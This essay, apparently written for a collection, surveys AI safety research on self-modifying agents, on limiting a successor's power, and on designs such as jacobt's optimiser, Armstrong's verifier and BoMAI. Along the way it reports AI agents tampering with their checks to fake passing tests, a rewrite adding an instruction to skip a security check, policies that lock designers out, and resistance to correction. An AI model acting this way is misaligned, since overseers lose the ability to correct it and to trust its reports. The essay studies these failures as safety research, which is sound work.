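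Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly supports the claim about power. Tarsney considers a maximiser with a randomly generated utility function that is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. If one position gives the agent every prospect that another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it. But many positions can't be ranked this way. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, while another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½ and leaves each of the rest at ⅙. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest gets ⅓ from the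 first position and ½ from the second, so it chooses the second. We therefore can't predict the agent's choice without knowing which kind of agent it is.

Tarsney finds the argument more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would find such a chance attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or had to sacrifice a lot to try. An optimiser in a city full of rivals, regulators and other powerful agents probably wouldn't have that chance.

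The depot's designers have written down a particular utility function, and the three scores already show which policy ranks highest under it, so the objection to the proposal doesn't depend on any of these theorems. Turner and Tadepalli add a reason not to expect much from replacing one rule based on expected utility with another. The remaining options are to limit more than S's own computation or to change what O scores.

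### Limiting more than the successor

A cap of 10^9 steps a day on all the computation a policy causes would allow the depot to schedule its vans directly and exclude the other two policies. If the depot handles 10,000 parcels a day, 900 parcels that the optimiser would have delivered on time would be late each day.

The harder problem is defining what a policy causes. Every delivery prompts customers to check their phones, and every change of route may lead other firms to replan theirs, all of which uses computation. If the designers counted only the computation beyond what would have happened with the depot closed, a policy that drove a rival out of business could rent more computers of its own, because the rival's idle ones would lower its total. S cannot trace these effects within its limits, so O would also have to answer questions about the expected number of steps. A cap on the average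 would still allow rare disasters, since a one-in-a-million chance of 10^14 steps adds only 10^8 to the average, well under the cap. A policy could also avoid any limit on computation by hiring 500 people to plan routes by hand.

One reply is to restrict the set of policies. If S can submit only tables that select from 16 route plans, it can't rent a computer, however highly that would score. This is the most dependable of the replies because nobody has to trace a policy's effects before ruling it out. But it depends on the designers having checked the 16 plans. If one of them is "ask the traffic authority to clear the route", a table that selects it can have large effects.

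The restriction is harder to impose on programs. In general, no procedure can tell from a program's text whether it will ever start another program, since such a procedure would solve the halting problem. The designers could instead use a language with no command for starting programs or contacting other machines. Commenters on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered a rule about what the agent builds, and one of them thought it "very tricky" to code a ban on becoming or unleashing a maximiser "or something similar". A narrow set of policies also excludes good ones that the designers didn't think of. If a flood closes half the city and none of the 25 reports covers floods, even the best table may be of little use to the depot.

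**Charge for resources in the utility function.** Suppose that direct scheduling uses no outside resources, renting uses 1 unit and the optimiser uses 10, and that the designers subtract a charge, λ, for each unit:

| Charge per unit | Direct scheduling | Renting | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.860 | −0.010 |

A maximiser builds the optimiser if the charge λ is below about 0.0033, rents if λ is between that and 0.06, and schedules directly if λ is higher. The designers have to set λ without knowing which policies S will find. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.85 responds less predictably, since all three policies remain acceptable to it when λ is 0.01.

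The penalty must also cover resources that other agents use on the depot's behalf. The off-switch design penalized only the agent's own actions, not a subagent's. If the depot is penalized only for computers rented in its own name, a policy that sets up a subsidiary to rent them avoids the penalty. Exact scores make such a gap more dangerous, because O's score for a policy will include everything the policy gains by exploiting the gap.

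Shortening the horizon can remove the value of slow plans. If O counts only today's parcels and the optimiser takes a week to build, building it has no value, but renting computers for the afternoon may still be worthwhile. Thorstad quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense when they value the future almost as much as the present. This gives some reason to prefer impatient agents, but Turner and colleagues' theorem that keeping options open tends to be optimal applies to impatient agents too.

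With a short horizon, the depot also loses any policy whose benefits come later, such as training its drivers. Effects after the deadline don't count toward a policy's score either, so a policy that rents computers for the day and never cancels the contract scores the same as one that cancels it at midnight.

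## What has been proved about when self-modification does harm

In the theorems on self-modification, an agent does harm only if it replaces itself with something that earns less expected utility than the original could have, judged by the original utility function. This definition excludes side effects that the function ignores, such as hoarded fuel or the traffic jams a scheduler causes while delivering every parcel.

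### Three ways to value a replacement

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts. One, such as sending out the vans, affects the world. The other names the policy that will choose the next action, and an agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In a variant of the model, the agent instead names the utility function that its next version will pursue. Computer programs are the natural choice of names, which fits the depot's strings.

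What the agent does with this ability depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each later event by the utility function it will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* agent judges later events by its current utility function, and predicts its later actions as if its current policy would go on choosing them.
- A *realistic* agent also judges by its current utility function, but predicts the actions that the new policy will really take.

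Suppose the depot's program earns 0.75 a day and considers two changes. One replaces it with a program that leaves the vans parked. The other makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Every action would then be equally good, and suppose that the program would leave the vans parked in this case too. The three kinds of agent value the options differently:

| Change | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
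|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Install the idle program | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Make utility always 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a chess player finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1, although its designers wanted it to look for good moves. They prove that such a change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent among all three options, so it may disable itself by accident. Only the realistic agent rejects both changes.

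For realistic agents, they prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. The "only if" half holds within their model because the three kinds of agent cover every combination of these two conditions. An agent that judges the future by its future utility function has the hedonistic problem whichever policy it expects to follow.

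*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, so the result doesn't distinguish the safe design from the unsafe one. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

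- The agent always takes an action with the highest expected value.
- It knows which actions will change it, and what each change will do.
- Utility and the agent's predictions depend on what happens in the world, and not on the modifications themselves.
- Only the agent can change its policy or utility function.
- Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor, γ, which is less than 1.

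The model also lets the agent make any change at any time. This makes the result stronger, since a less capable agent has fewer ways to damage itself.

In this model, a policy maps histories to actions and takes no time to run. A faster computer running the same policy therefore has no value in the model, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether S would want to buy one.

Whether O makes S realistic, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, depends on how the designers define the scores. They might have O calculate scores as if the submitted string stayed in control of the depot throughout. Those scores would be ignorant, and a string that overwrote itself with the idle program on its second day would score as well as an otherwise identical string that didn't.

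The assumption that S is most likely to break is perfect optimisation, because S may never submit the best string.

### Agents that optimise imperfectly

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose actions up to ε worse than the best, or it may optimise perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or too strong a preference for early rewards.

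The damage at a later time t is the best expected utility still attainable from the situation the agent has reached, minus what the modified agent will attain. This loss is not discounted for the time that has already passed. If γ is 0.9, a perfect record from any day onwards is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent can lose at most 10.

For an agent that optimises imperfectly, the expected loss at time t is at most

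min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

and Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this limit. The limit grows because a loss of δ at time t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ in the first decision, which has to be within ε of the best only as things look at the start. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 on day 1, about 0.1 on day 23, about 1 on day 45, and the full 10 from day 67.

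In the depot example, their construction would be a chain of daily programs, each of which installs the next. The first 66 deliver every parcel on time, and all the later ones deliver nothing. Discounted to day 1, the loss from day 67 onwards is 0.9^66 × 10, or just under 0.01, so the first program is within ε of the best. But on day 67 the depot loses everything it could still have earned. With heavier discounting this could happen sooner, by day 9 if γ = 0.5.

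The limit also applies only to the average loss over possible histories, so it allows a large loss after a rare event. Suppose a flood warning arrives on the first day with probability 0.001, and a program responds to the warning by delivering nothing from the next day on. The program loses 9 if the warning arrives, but only 0.009 on average.

The other three imperfections do not get worse over time. An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge will only make changes it judges harmless, so its later versions keep using the same nearly correct knowledge. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a day, the agent can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, whether on day 1 or day 1,000. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65.

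A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can have either seven perfect days followed by nothing, or seven days of nothing followed by perfect days forever. With a factor of 0.9, these are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. With the right factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

These figures are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline in this way. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Whether the growing losses matter depends on why the agent discounts. If later deliveries really are worth less, only the loss of ε at the start matters. If the designers added the discount to make planning easier, the later losses matter too, and by day 67 the depot may be delivering nothing.

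### A successor with a query budget

A perfect oracle removes the three imperfections that stay constant if its designers gave it the right utility function, beliefs and discount factor. S may still optimise imperfectly, because a small budget may keep it from finding the best string, and this imperfection can grow. Tětek and colleagues' theorem on imperfect optimisers is therefore the one that applies to S in general.

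Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers cases where S's search is in effect exhaustive. S finds the best 100-bit string with 376 value queries for the depot's table, or with 101 best-completion queries for any table, so ε is 0. S is then a perfect optimiser only among 100-bit strings, and a longer policy might do better.

When S misses the best string, the later losses can occur without self-modification. A single fixed program could deliver parcels for 66 days and then stop, and S might choose it for the same reason that an imperfect agent might start the chain. Tětek and colleagues show that the loss stays within ε in any situation where the agent in charge is still within ε of the best. Searching again every morning would therefore help if each search came within ε of the best and no earlier string had removed S from control.

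The designers could also drop the discount and have O add up utility over a fixed period, such as a year. A loss on any day then counts in full when measured from the start. If S's string is within 2 of the best possible total for the year, the expected loss from any later date to the end of the year is also at most 2. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case for future work, but this bound follows from the same step in their proof with γ set to 1.

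A short horizon has the opposite effect. Suppose O counts only today's parcels, and each night the program in charge installs a replacement that will attain 99% of the value the old program would have. O's scores never include the missing 1%, because the loss falls on later days. After 10 rewrites the depot keeps about 90% of the original value, after 100 about 37%, and after 500 less than 1%. The designers might shorten the horizon to make slow, ambitious plans worthless, but O could then no longer detect a slow decline.

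### Approval by proof

A parent without an oracle could require a proof before handing over control. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

An agent has trouble proving that its successor is safe when the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose that parent and successor both use a proof system, T, and each acts only on plans that T proves safe. The parent can't check all the successor's plans in advance without doing all the successor's thinking itself, so it needs a general argument that whatever T proves safe really is safe, and it has to make that argument within T.

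Löb's theorem blocks this. If T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. A parent that established the general rule could therefore prove any plan safe, including a plan to block the city's roads. The parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose reliability T can prove, but that successor can approve only a successor that uses an even weaker one. If the parent has ten such systems below its own, the chain ends after ten handovers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

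O lets S avoid the obstacle. S submits a string that installs the successor, O returns 0.93, and S compares that score with the scores of other strings, without having to reason about the successor's proofs or its own. But S now has to rely on O, and on the utility function and prior behind O's scores, and it can't check any of them. If the successor also consults O, the self-reference moves into O, which must then be a reflective oracle.

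The score is also weaker than a proof of safety, because 0.93 is an average, while a proof would cover every plan the successor might carry out. A successor could get that score by delivering 93% of parcels every day, or by having a 93% chance of delivering everything and a 7% chance of closing the depot for good.

If the designers replace O with a working program, they face a further limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that must always stop and either accept or reject a proposed update. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Their counterexample, which resembles the depot's contrary program, is an update that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

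Even a program that only has to find one improvement in a list, whenever the list contains one, fails on a list made up of a similar update and copies of the old agent. A gate that can toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time also fails, because an ordinary computer can work through all its possible coin tosses and find the more likely verdict. A reflective oracle, which may also answer at random, avoids the contradiction because no program can work out its answers this way.

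Moser and colleagues recover the guarantees by limiting the problem. If the gate has a finite list of proposals and runs each one for a fixed number of steps, it can find an improvement whenever the list contains one. S's query budget provides the finite list. But the guarantee applies only to the score over those steps. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every update raises this limited score and lowers the true score. At the depot, a gate that simulates 30 days might accept a series of updates that save time by putting off repairs until day 31.

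### Agents that approve of their own kind

Demski sketches conditions under which a parent would leave its successor unmodified. Here, one agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with them trusts its later selves, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so Demski's agents maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

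The simplest of these theorems is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as S does. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to solder and then behave as the rewired robot would. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

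There are two reasons to doubt that this applies to S. First, Demski assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results don't depend on how it thinks or what kind of processor it runs on. The depot isn't fair if a slow program sends the vans out late. Second, the counterpart policy must be available to S. A 100-bit string can install a large scheduler by name, but a string that did the same scheduling itself might need millions of bits. S can submit only the string that installs the scheduler, and will do so if it scores higher than the other strings S has tried. The length limit, which was meant to keep S small, would then lead it to build something large. Everitt and colleagues faced a similar gap because some policies in their model have no name, so they add one for the optimal policy.

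Demski finds the simplest theorem unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no agent has to trust another. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to choose its whole policy at once.

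Demski proves that the one-action-at-a-time agent has no motive to modify itself if it is free of such problems and meets several other conditions. One is that each modification changes the agent's response to a single observation and can't trigger further modifications. Another is that the agent's estimate of the value of its later choice is at least the value of the best choice, though it need not know what it will choose. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and considers the assumption rather strong.

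A best-completion query provides this knowledge. Value queries give S more realistic information about its successors. O might return 0.80 for a policy that leaves tomorrow's choice to a copy of S with 1,000 queries, and 0.83 for one that leaves it to a copy with a million. S would then prefer to give its successor the larger budget. In Demski's terms, S doesn't trust its later self, and its small budget doesn't tile.

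Demski presents all of these results as preliminary. They assume that agents can reason accurately about their own expectations, and a realistic version would have to cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. O removes much of that uncertainty for S, but any working substitute for O would bring it back.

### Limits on what a learner can become

The theorems so far take the agent's beliefs as given. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead study agents that learn from a limited number of examples and can rewrite how they learn. They measure the capacity of a family of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. They prove that an agent keeps its general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if all the rules it could reach by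 modifying itself, taken together, have a bounded VC dimension.

One of their examples is a learner that sorts cases into two classes with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 49 can fit any 50 data points. If the depot used such a learner to predict late days from the morning's traffic level, it could match 50 days of records perfectly even if a coin toss had decided each one. Each increase in degree would look like an improvement, but the predictions for day 51 would be no better than chance.

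The proposed remedy is a *Two-Gate* rule. The agent may adopt a change only if its new rules stay within a family of fixed capacity and its error on separate test data falls by at least a set margin. Suppose measured and true error differ by at most 0.02 for every rule in the family, and the designers want each change to reduce true error by at least 0.01. Measured error must then fall by at least 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. If true error starts at 0.25 and the best possible is 0.05, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

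This rule prevents the decline that Moser and colleagues describe, because the capacity limit keeps the measured error close to the true error. That holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the test data, and they no longer do if the depot's own policy changes the traffic. The gates must also stay in place. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent able to edit the gates may have an incentive to weaken them. Adding gates to guard the first ones leads to a regress, since the added gates need guarding too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

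S does not need these results while it has the imaginary O, because O's scores are exact and nothing has to be estimated from data. The results matter if a learned predictor replaces O. The limit on string length then also limits capacity, since a family of 2^100 yes-or-no rules has a VC dimension of at most 100. But this capacity limit does not hold if a string installs a learner that is free to expand its own rules.

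Reducing an agent's memory can also do harm. Wang and colleagues prove that some problems an ordinary computer can learn cannot be learned by a machine with a fixed, finite memory. A parent that handed over to S and a learned predictor would therefore have to leave enough memory for the predictor to keep learning, even if S needed only a few hundred bits.

### Whether the designers can still correct the agent

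In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent can pass every test of its present behaviour while becoming harder to correct. In their simplest example, a learner adjusts to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight it gives to the corrections. If that weight falls to a hundredth of its original value, it takes a hundred corrections to have the effect that one had before. This happens if corrections tend to lower the learner's utility, even if the learner has no aim of resisting its designers. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about advanced systems, supported by a small simulation.

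Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent that preserves its goals will resist its designers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function. If the designers intended it to learn its utility function gradually, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

S has no learning process to protect, and its designers can correct it by giving O a new utility function and running the search again, but only if the policy already in operation lets them. Suppose the present policy earns 0.90, and there is an even chance that the designers will replace it with one that is better for the city but earns only 0.60 by the old utility function. A policy that allows the replacement scores 0.75 and one that locks the designers out scores 0.90, so S will choose the second if it submits both.

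## Designs that limit the successor and test it before it runs

Three designs, from 2012, 2015 and 2019, try to ensure that a new agent gains nothing from policies with large outside effects, such as building the depot's optimiser.

### A self-rewriting optimiser with a step limit

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a 2012 forum post by a user called jacobt, combined a step limit, a fixed evaluator and a succession of programs. The central program, the optimiser, looks for good solutions to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a mathematical proof. One of these problems is to write a better optimiser.

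Each problem comes with a scorer, which rates any answer from 0 to 1, and a charge, c, for each computing step. An optimiser that takes n steps earns

max(0, rating of the answer − c × n)

and the machine stops it after 1/c steps. If c is one millionth, the limit is a million steps, and an answer rated 0.9 after 200,000 steps earns 0.7. An optimiser that used up its whole allowance would earn nothing even without the cut-off.

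A second formula rates the optimiser as a whole:

max(0, [total earned on the training problems − 0.1 × L] / P)

Here P is the number of training problems and L is the length of the optimiser's compressed code in bits. Without the length penalty, the best program would contain the best known answer to every training problem. With 1,000 problems, a 2,000-bit program that earns 800 gets a score of 0.6, and no program longer than 10,000 bits can score above 0. Because 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 characters, a serious version would need far more problems or a smaller penalty. The post leaves open how large the penalty should be.

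The system runs the current optimiser on the problem of writing an optimiser with a higher score. If it succeeds, the new program replaces the current one. If it fails, the system halves c, which doubles the step limit, and tries again. After ten failures in a row, a limit of a million steps has grown to about a billion. The search for a successor therefore has no fixed limit like t, although each candidate is still subject to the step limits of the training problems.

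The safety argument in the post depends more on the scoring than on the step limit. A candidate replaces the current program only if it does better on the training problems now. A candidate that gave up performance now to gain resources later would score lower, so the system would discard it. As a further precaution, jacobt would disconnect the computer from the internet while the optimiser runs.

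This scorer is much narrower than O. Suppose a candidate scheduler would rent a data centre once it took charge of the depot. O would count the parcels that the data centre helped to deliver, whereas jacobt's scorer would count only the candidate's answers to the training problems. As long as the candidate can't reach outside computers during the test, it gets no credit for planning to use them.

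A thought experiment in the comments supports the argument. A person locked in a room receives a reward for each problem they solve, and one of the problems is to write a program that will replace them. One commenter said they would hide a function in the program to try to free its author. But in jacobt's version, the person dies before the program runs, so they would get no further reward for rigging it.

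### Why immediate scores may not be enough

The thought experiment assumes that the person wants only the reward. Another commenter asked what would happen if the first optimiser were a crude simulation of a human brain that wanted to take over the world and knew how the experiment worked. It could answer the questions well and write successors that did the same and shared its aims, and their scores would look the same as those of honest optimisers. Jacobt replied that nobody should start with such a program, and that most machine-learning programs have no aims about the outside world. The commenter answered that most machine-learning techniques also can't drive this kind of self-improvement.

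The programs might also develop new aims along the way. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for solving immediate problems, yet people now care about things that never affected survival. Jacobt accepted that this kind of "goal drift" was possible, but thought the goal of solving the problems was simple and would lead to good scores. However, the length penalty may favour goal-directed programs, because a general ability to model the world and pursue goals may take less code than a long list of particular tricks.

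A candidate judged only on its current answers may still score higher if it works out where its questions come from. If the training problems come from the depot's own records, a candidate that models how the staff picked them can guess what the next one will look like. The system will keep this ability if it raises the score even once. The test would therefore select for much of the knowledge about the staff and their computer that a program would need to manipulate them. That knowledge gives the program no reason to do so, so this objection also depends on something like goal drift to supply the motive.

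The post itself describes a cruder way to beat the test. A bug might give a high score to any program that accesses memory in a certain pattern. The length penalty could then favour a short program that follows a general rule, such as "do whatever makes the score variable large", over one that memorises the pattern.

### Programs that have since rewritten themselves

Researchers have since built programs that rewrite themselves under a fixed evaluator. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a simple coding agent made up of an unchanging language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a programming test in a sandbox, with a strict time limit. The agents can't change the rule that decides which of them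 to modify next.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its improvements were not all specific to SWE-bench.

Unlike the 2012 design, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps versions that score worse than their parents. Two such versions were ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent. Jacobt saw no reason why accepting only immediate improvements should be insufficient, but these two ancestors are some evidence that it is insufficient. The evidence is indirect, because neither of the two systems that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison accepted only improvements.

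In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from claiming that its tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The agent's code marked every real use of a tool, and a hidden checker looked for the same marks in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. The agents couldn't change the checker, but they could edit the code that produced the marks. One agent removed that code, against its instructions, and got a perfect score of 2.0 after two rewrites without solving the problem. The best honest agent scored 1.67. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could read the checker's code.

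*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a more recent system that follows the 2012 design's rule of accepting only improvements. AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, and accepts a rewrite only if the new agent gets the best grade so far on data that the agent never sees. Every agent has the same dollar budget for each task, which covers its language model and running any code it writes. In eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

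The grade didn't measure *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without improving the intended result. But the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, so selection by a fixed grade doesn't always encourage cheating. The final agent included a useful patch for a faulty scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever one failed. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the scoring ran.

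The fixed budget produced a more efficient agent, as bounded optimality would suggest. On two of the test sets, the final agent's prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the first agent's, which left it more money for searching.

Jacobt also expected each improved optimiser to be better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an improved agent in charge of the rewriting. Over three runs, the grade reached an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-developed agent was in charge. They call the result inconclusive. Such tests need a fixed budget because extra attempts can make an unchanged improver look better, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that one unchanging program with the same fixed outside resource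 could, in principle, simulate the whole process of self-modification. S could therefore become faster or better by rewriting itself, but it could still compute only what some fixed program with access to O could.

Other work also tries to judge a rewrite without running it, which is part of what O does. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, fitted a simple formula to 96 rewrites they had already tested, then used it to pick which of eight new rewrites to test at each step. The formula's rankings correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.18 to 0.34). Agents built on GPT-4o still reached 87.0% on problems kept back for the final test, compared with 85.1% for a rival method that used the same number of evaluations. That gap could be due to chance, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two methods were almost level, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

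The rival method comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. An oracle for the rating would therefore be nearly as useful as O. But the 2012 safety argument holds only if the score ignores descendants, because otherwise a rewrite can win by giving up performance now for gains later.

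Some researchers have also stopped using a fixed evaluator. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a fixed evaluator leaves a system exposed to reward hacking and to tests that become too easy. Its system searches for better evaluators as well as better agents, and adopts a new evaluator only after comparing it with independent ground truth. Pu and colleagues point out that when the criteria change too, a higher score may show only that something else is being measured. They also describe an experiment in which rigged test tasks led a self-modifying system to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction, even after further rounds on clean tests.

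### A designer and a verifier with opposed goals

Armstrong limits the new agent, S, by using two other agents whose goals conflict. S will pursue a task, u, and v is some other goal. A designer, which maximises u − v, writes S. A verifier, which maximises εu + v for some very small ε, reads the designer's reasoning and decides whether S may run. The designer can affect the world only by creating S. When it writes S, it doesn't yet know what u and v are, only that u can easily get close to its maximum.

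Let Δu and Δv be the changes in expected u and v if S runs. The verifier allows S only if

εΔu + Δv ≥ 0, or equivalently Δv ≥ −εΔu

The designer gains Δu − Δv, so it scores highest when u is as high as possible and v is as low as the verifier will accept. If ε is 0.01 and S raises u by 0.4, the verifier will accept a loss of at most 0.004 in v. The best design therefore brings u close to its maximum and leaves v almost unchanged. Since the designer doesn't know v, S has to pass this test for almost any v. Resources are finite, so if S used a lot of them, less would be left for most other goals. Armstrong concludes that the test should work as a general limit on S's impact.

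Suppose the depot delivers half its parcels on time without S. Scheduling the vans directly raises that share to 0.90 without affecting v, so the verifier allows it. The large optimiser raises it to 0.99 but buys up the city's fuel, which lowers v by 0.1. The verifier's total is 0.01 × 0.49 − 0.1, or about −0.095, so it forbids the optimiser.

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong had listed the properties he wanted from such an agent. Its existence should reveal little about the future and make little difference to other goals. It should not give much help to an agent that maximises u, or much resistance to one that minimises u. He also suggested testing the finished design by giving the agent imaginary destructive powers that it could use without losing anything, and seeing whether it would kill everyone.

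Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, asked in the comments on the designer-and-verifier scheme what would happen if none of the possible goals v resembled human values. S might then destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong replied that S would have to kill or neutralise people, which would make it easier for a future v-maximiser to achieve its goal. The verifier expects to exist in that future, so it would count the change as an effect on v. It would register even lobotomising everyone as a large impact, without anyone having to define lobotomy. Taylor thought this made sense but gave a counterexample to it.

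In the counterexample, the designer works out how well each v would do by default. It then builds S to pick a utility function at random from those of the form εu + v and εu − v, covering almost every possible v, and to let an agent with that function take over the world. The designer sets the odds so that the expected value of each v stays almost the same. For example, if v ranges from 0 to 1 and would be 0.3 without S, a 30% chance of an agent that raises v to 1 and a 70% chance of one that lowers it to 0 keep the expected value at 0.3. The calculation is longer with thousands of possible goals, but the verifier still finds no loss. Every agent that could be picked also puts some effort into u, which is easy to satisfy, but the one that takes over almost certainly doesn't share human values.

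The doubly bounded satisficer has the same weakness. Armstrong had suggested giving extra weight to whichever v does worst, but this doesn't help when no expected value falls. Taylor had earlier suggested adding a second verifier that maximises εu − v. Together the two verifiers would require Δv to lie between −εΔu and εΔu, but the lottery meets that condition too. The scheme might work better if the possible goals matched those a powerful future agent is likely to have, provided human values are probable enough among them.

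### An agent that plans for one episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This continues for a fixed number of steps, called an episode. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and the remaining rewards are 0.

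BoMAI chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then all of that episode's rewards are settled, so gaining power outside wouldn't increase its reward. The argument doesn't require BoMAI to be weak, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to be far better than people at earning reward.

But BoMAI has to learn these facts. It considers many possible models of the world and plans using the most probable one. In one model, its reward is the number that the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the past equally well. If BoMAI plans using the second, it might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that would alter the memory.

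Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising memory. They multiply a world-model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it uses to predict events during an episode. Memory used between episodes is not penalised, so an accurate model can update its representation of the outside world then and hold it fixed while the door is shut. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track both the room and the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. If β is 0.1, ten extra units of memory make a model's prior probability ten billion times smaller.

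A *benign* world-model is, roughly, one in which an episode's actions can't affect that episode's reward through the outside world. The safety theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability of the following event approaches 1:

from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable world-model is always benign

A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less and less often as BoMAI learns. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

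The safety theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. These could be all computable functions, so no real computer could run BoMAI as defined.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model.
- Nobody tampers with the computer that runs BoMAI.

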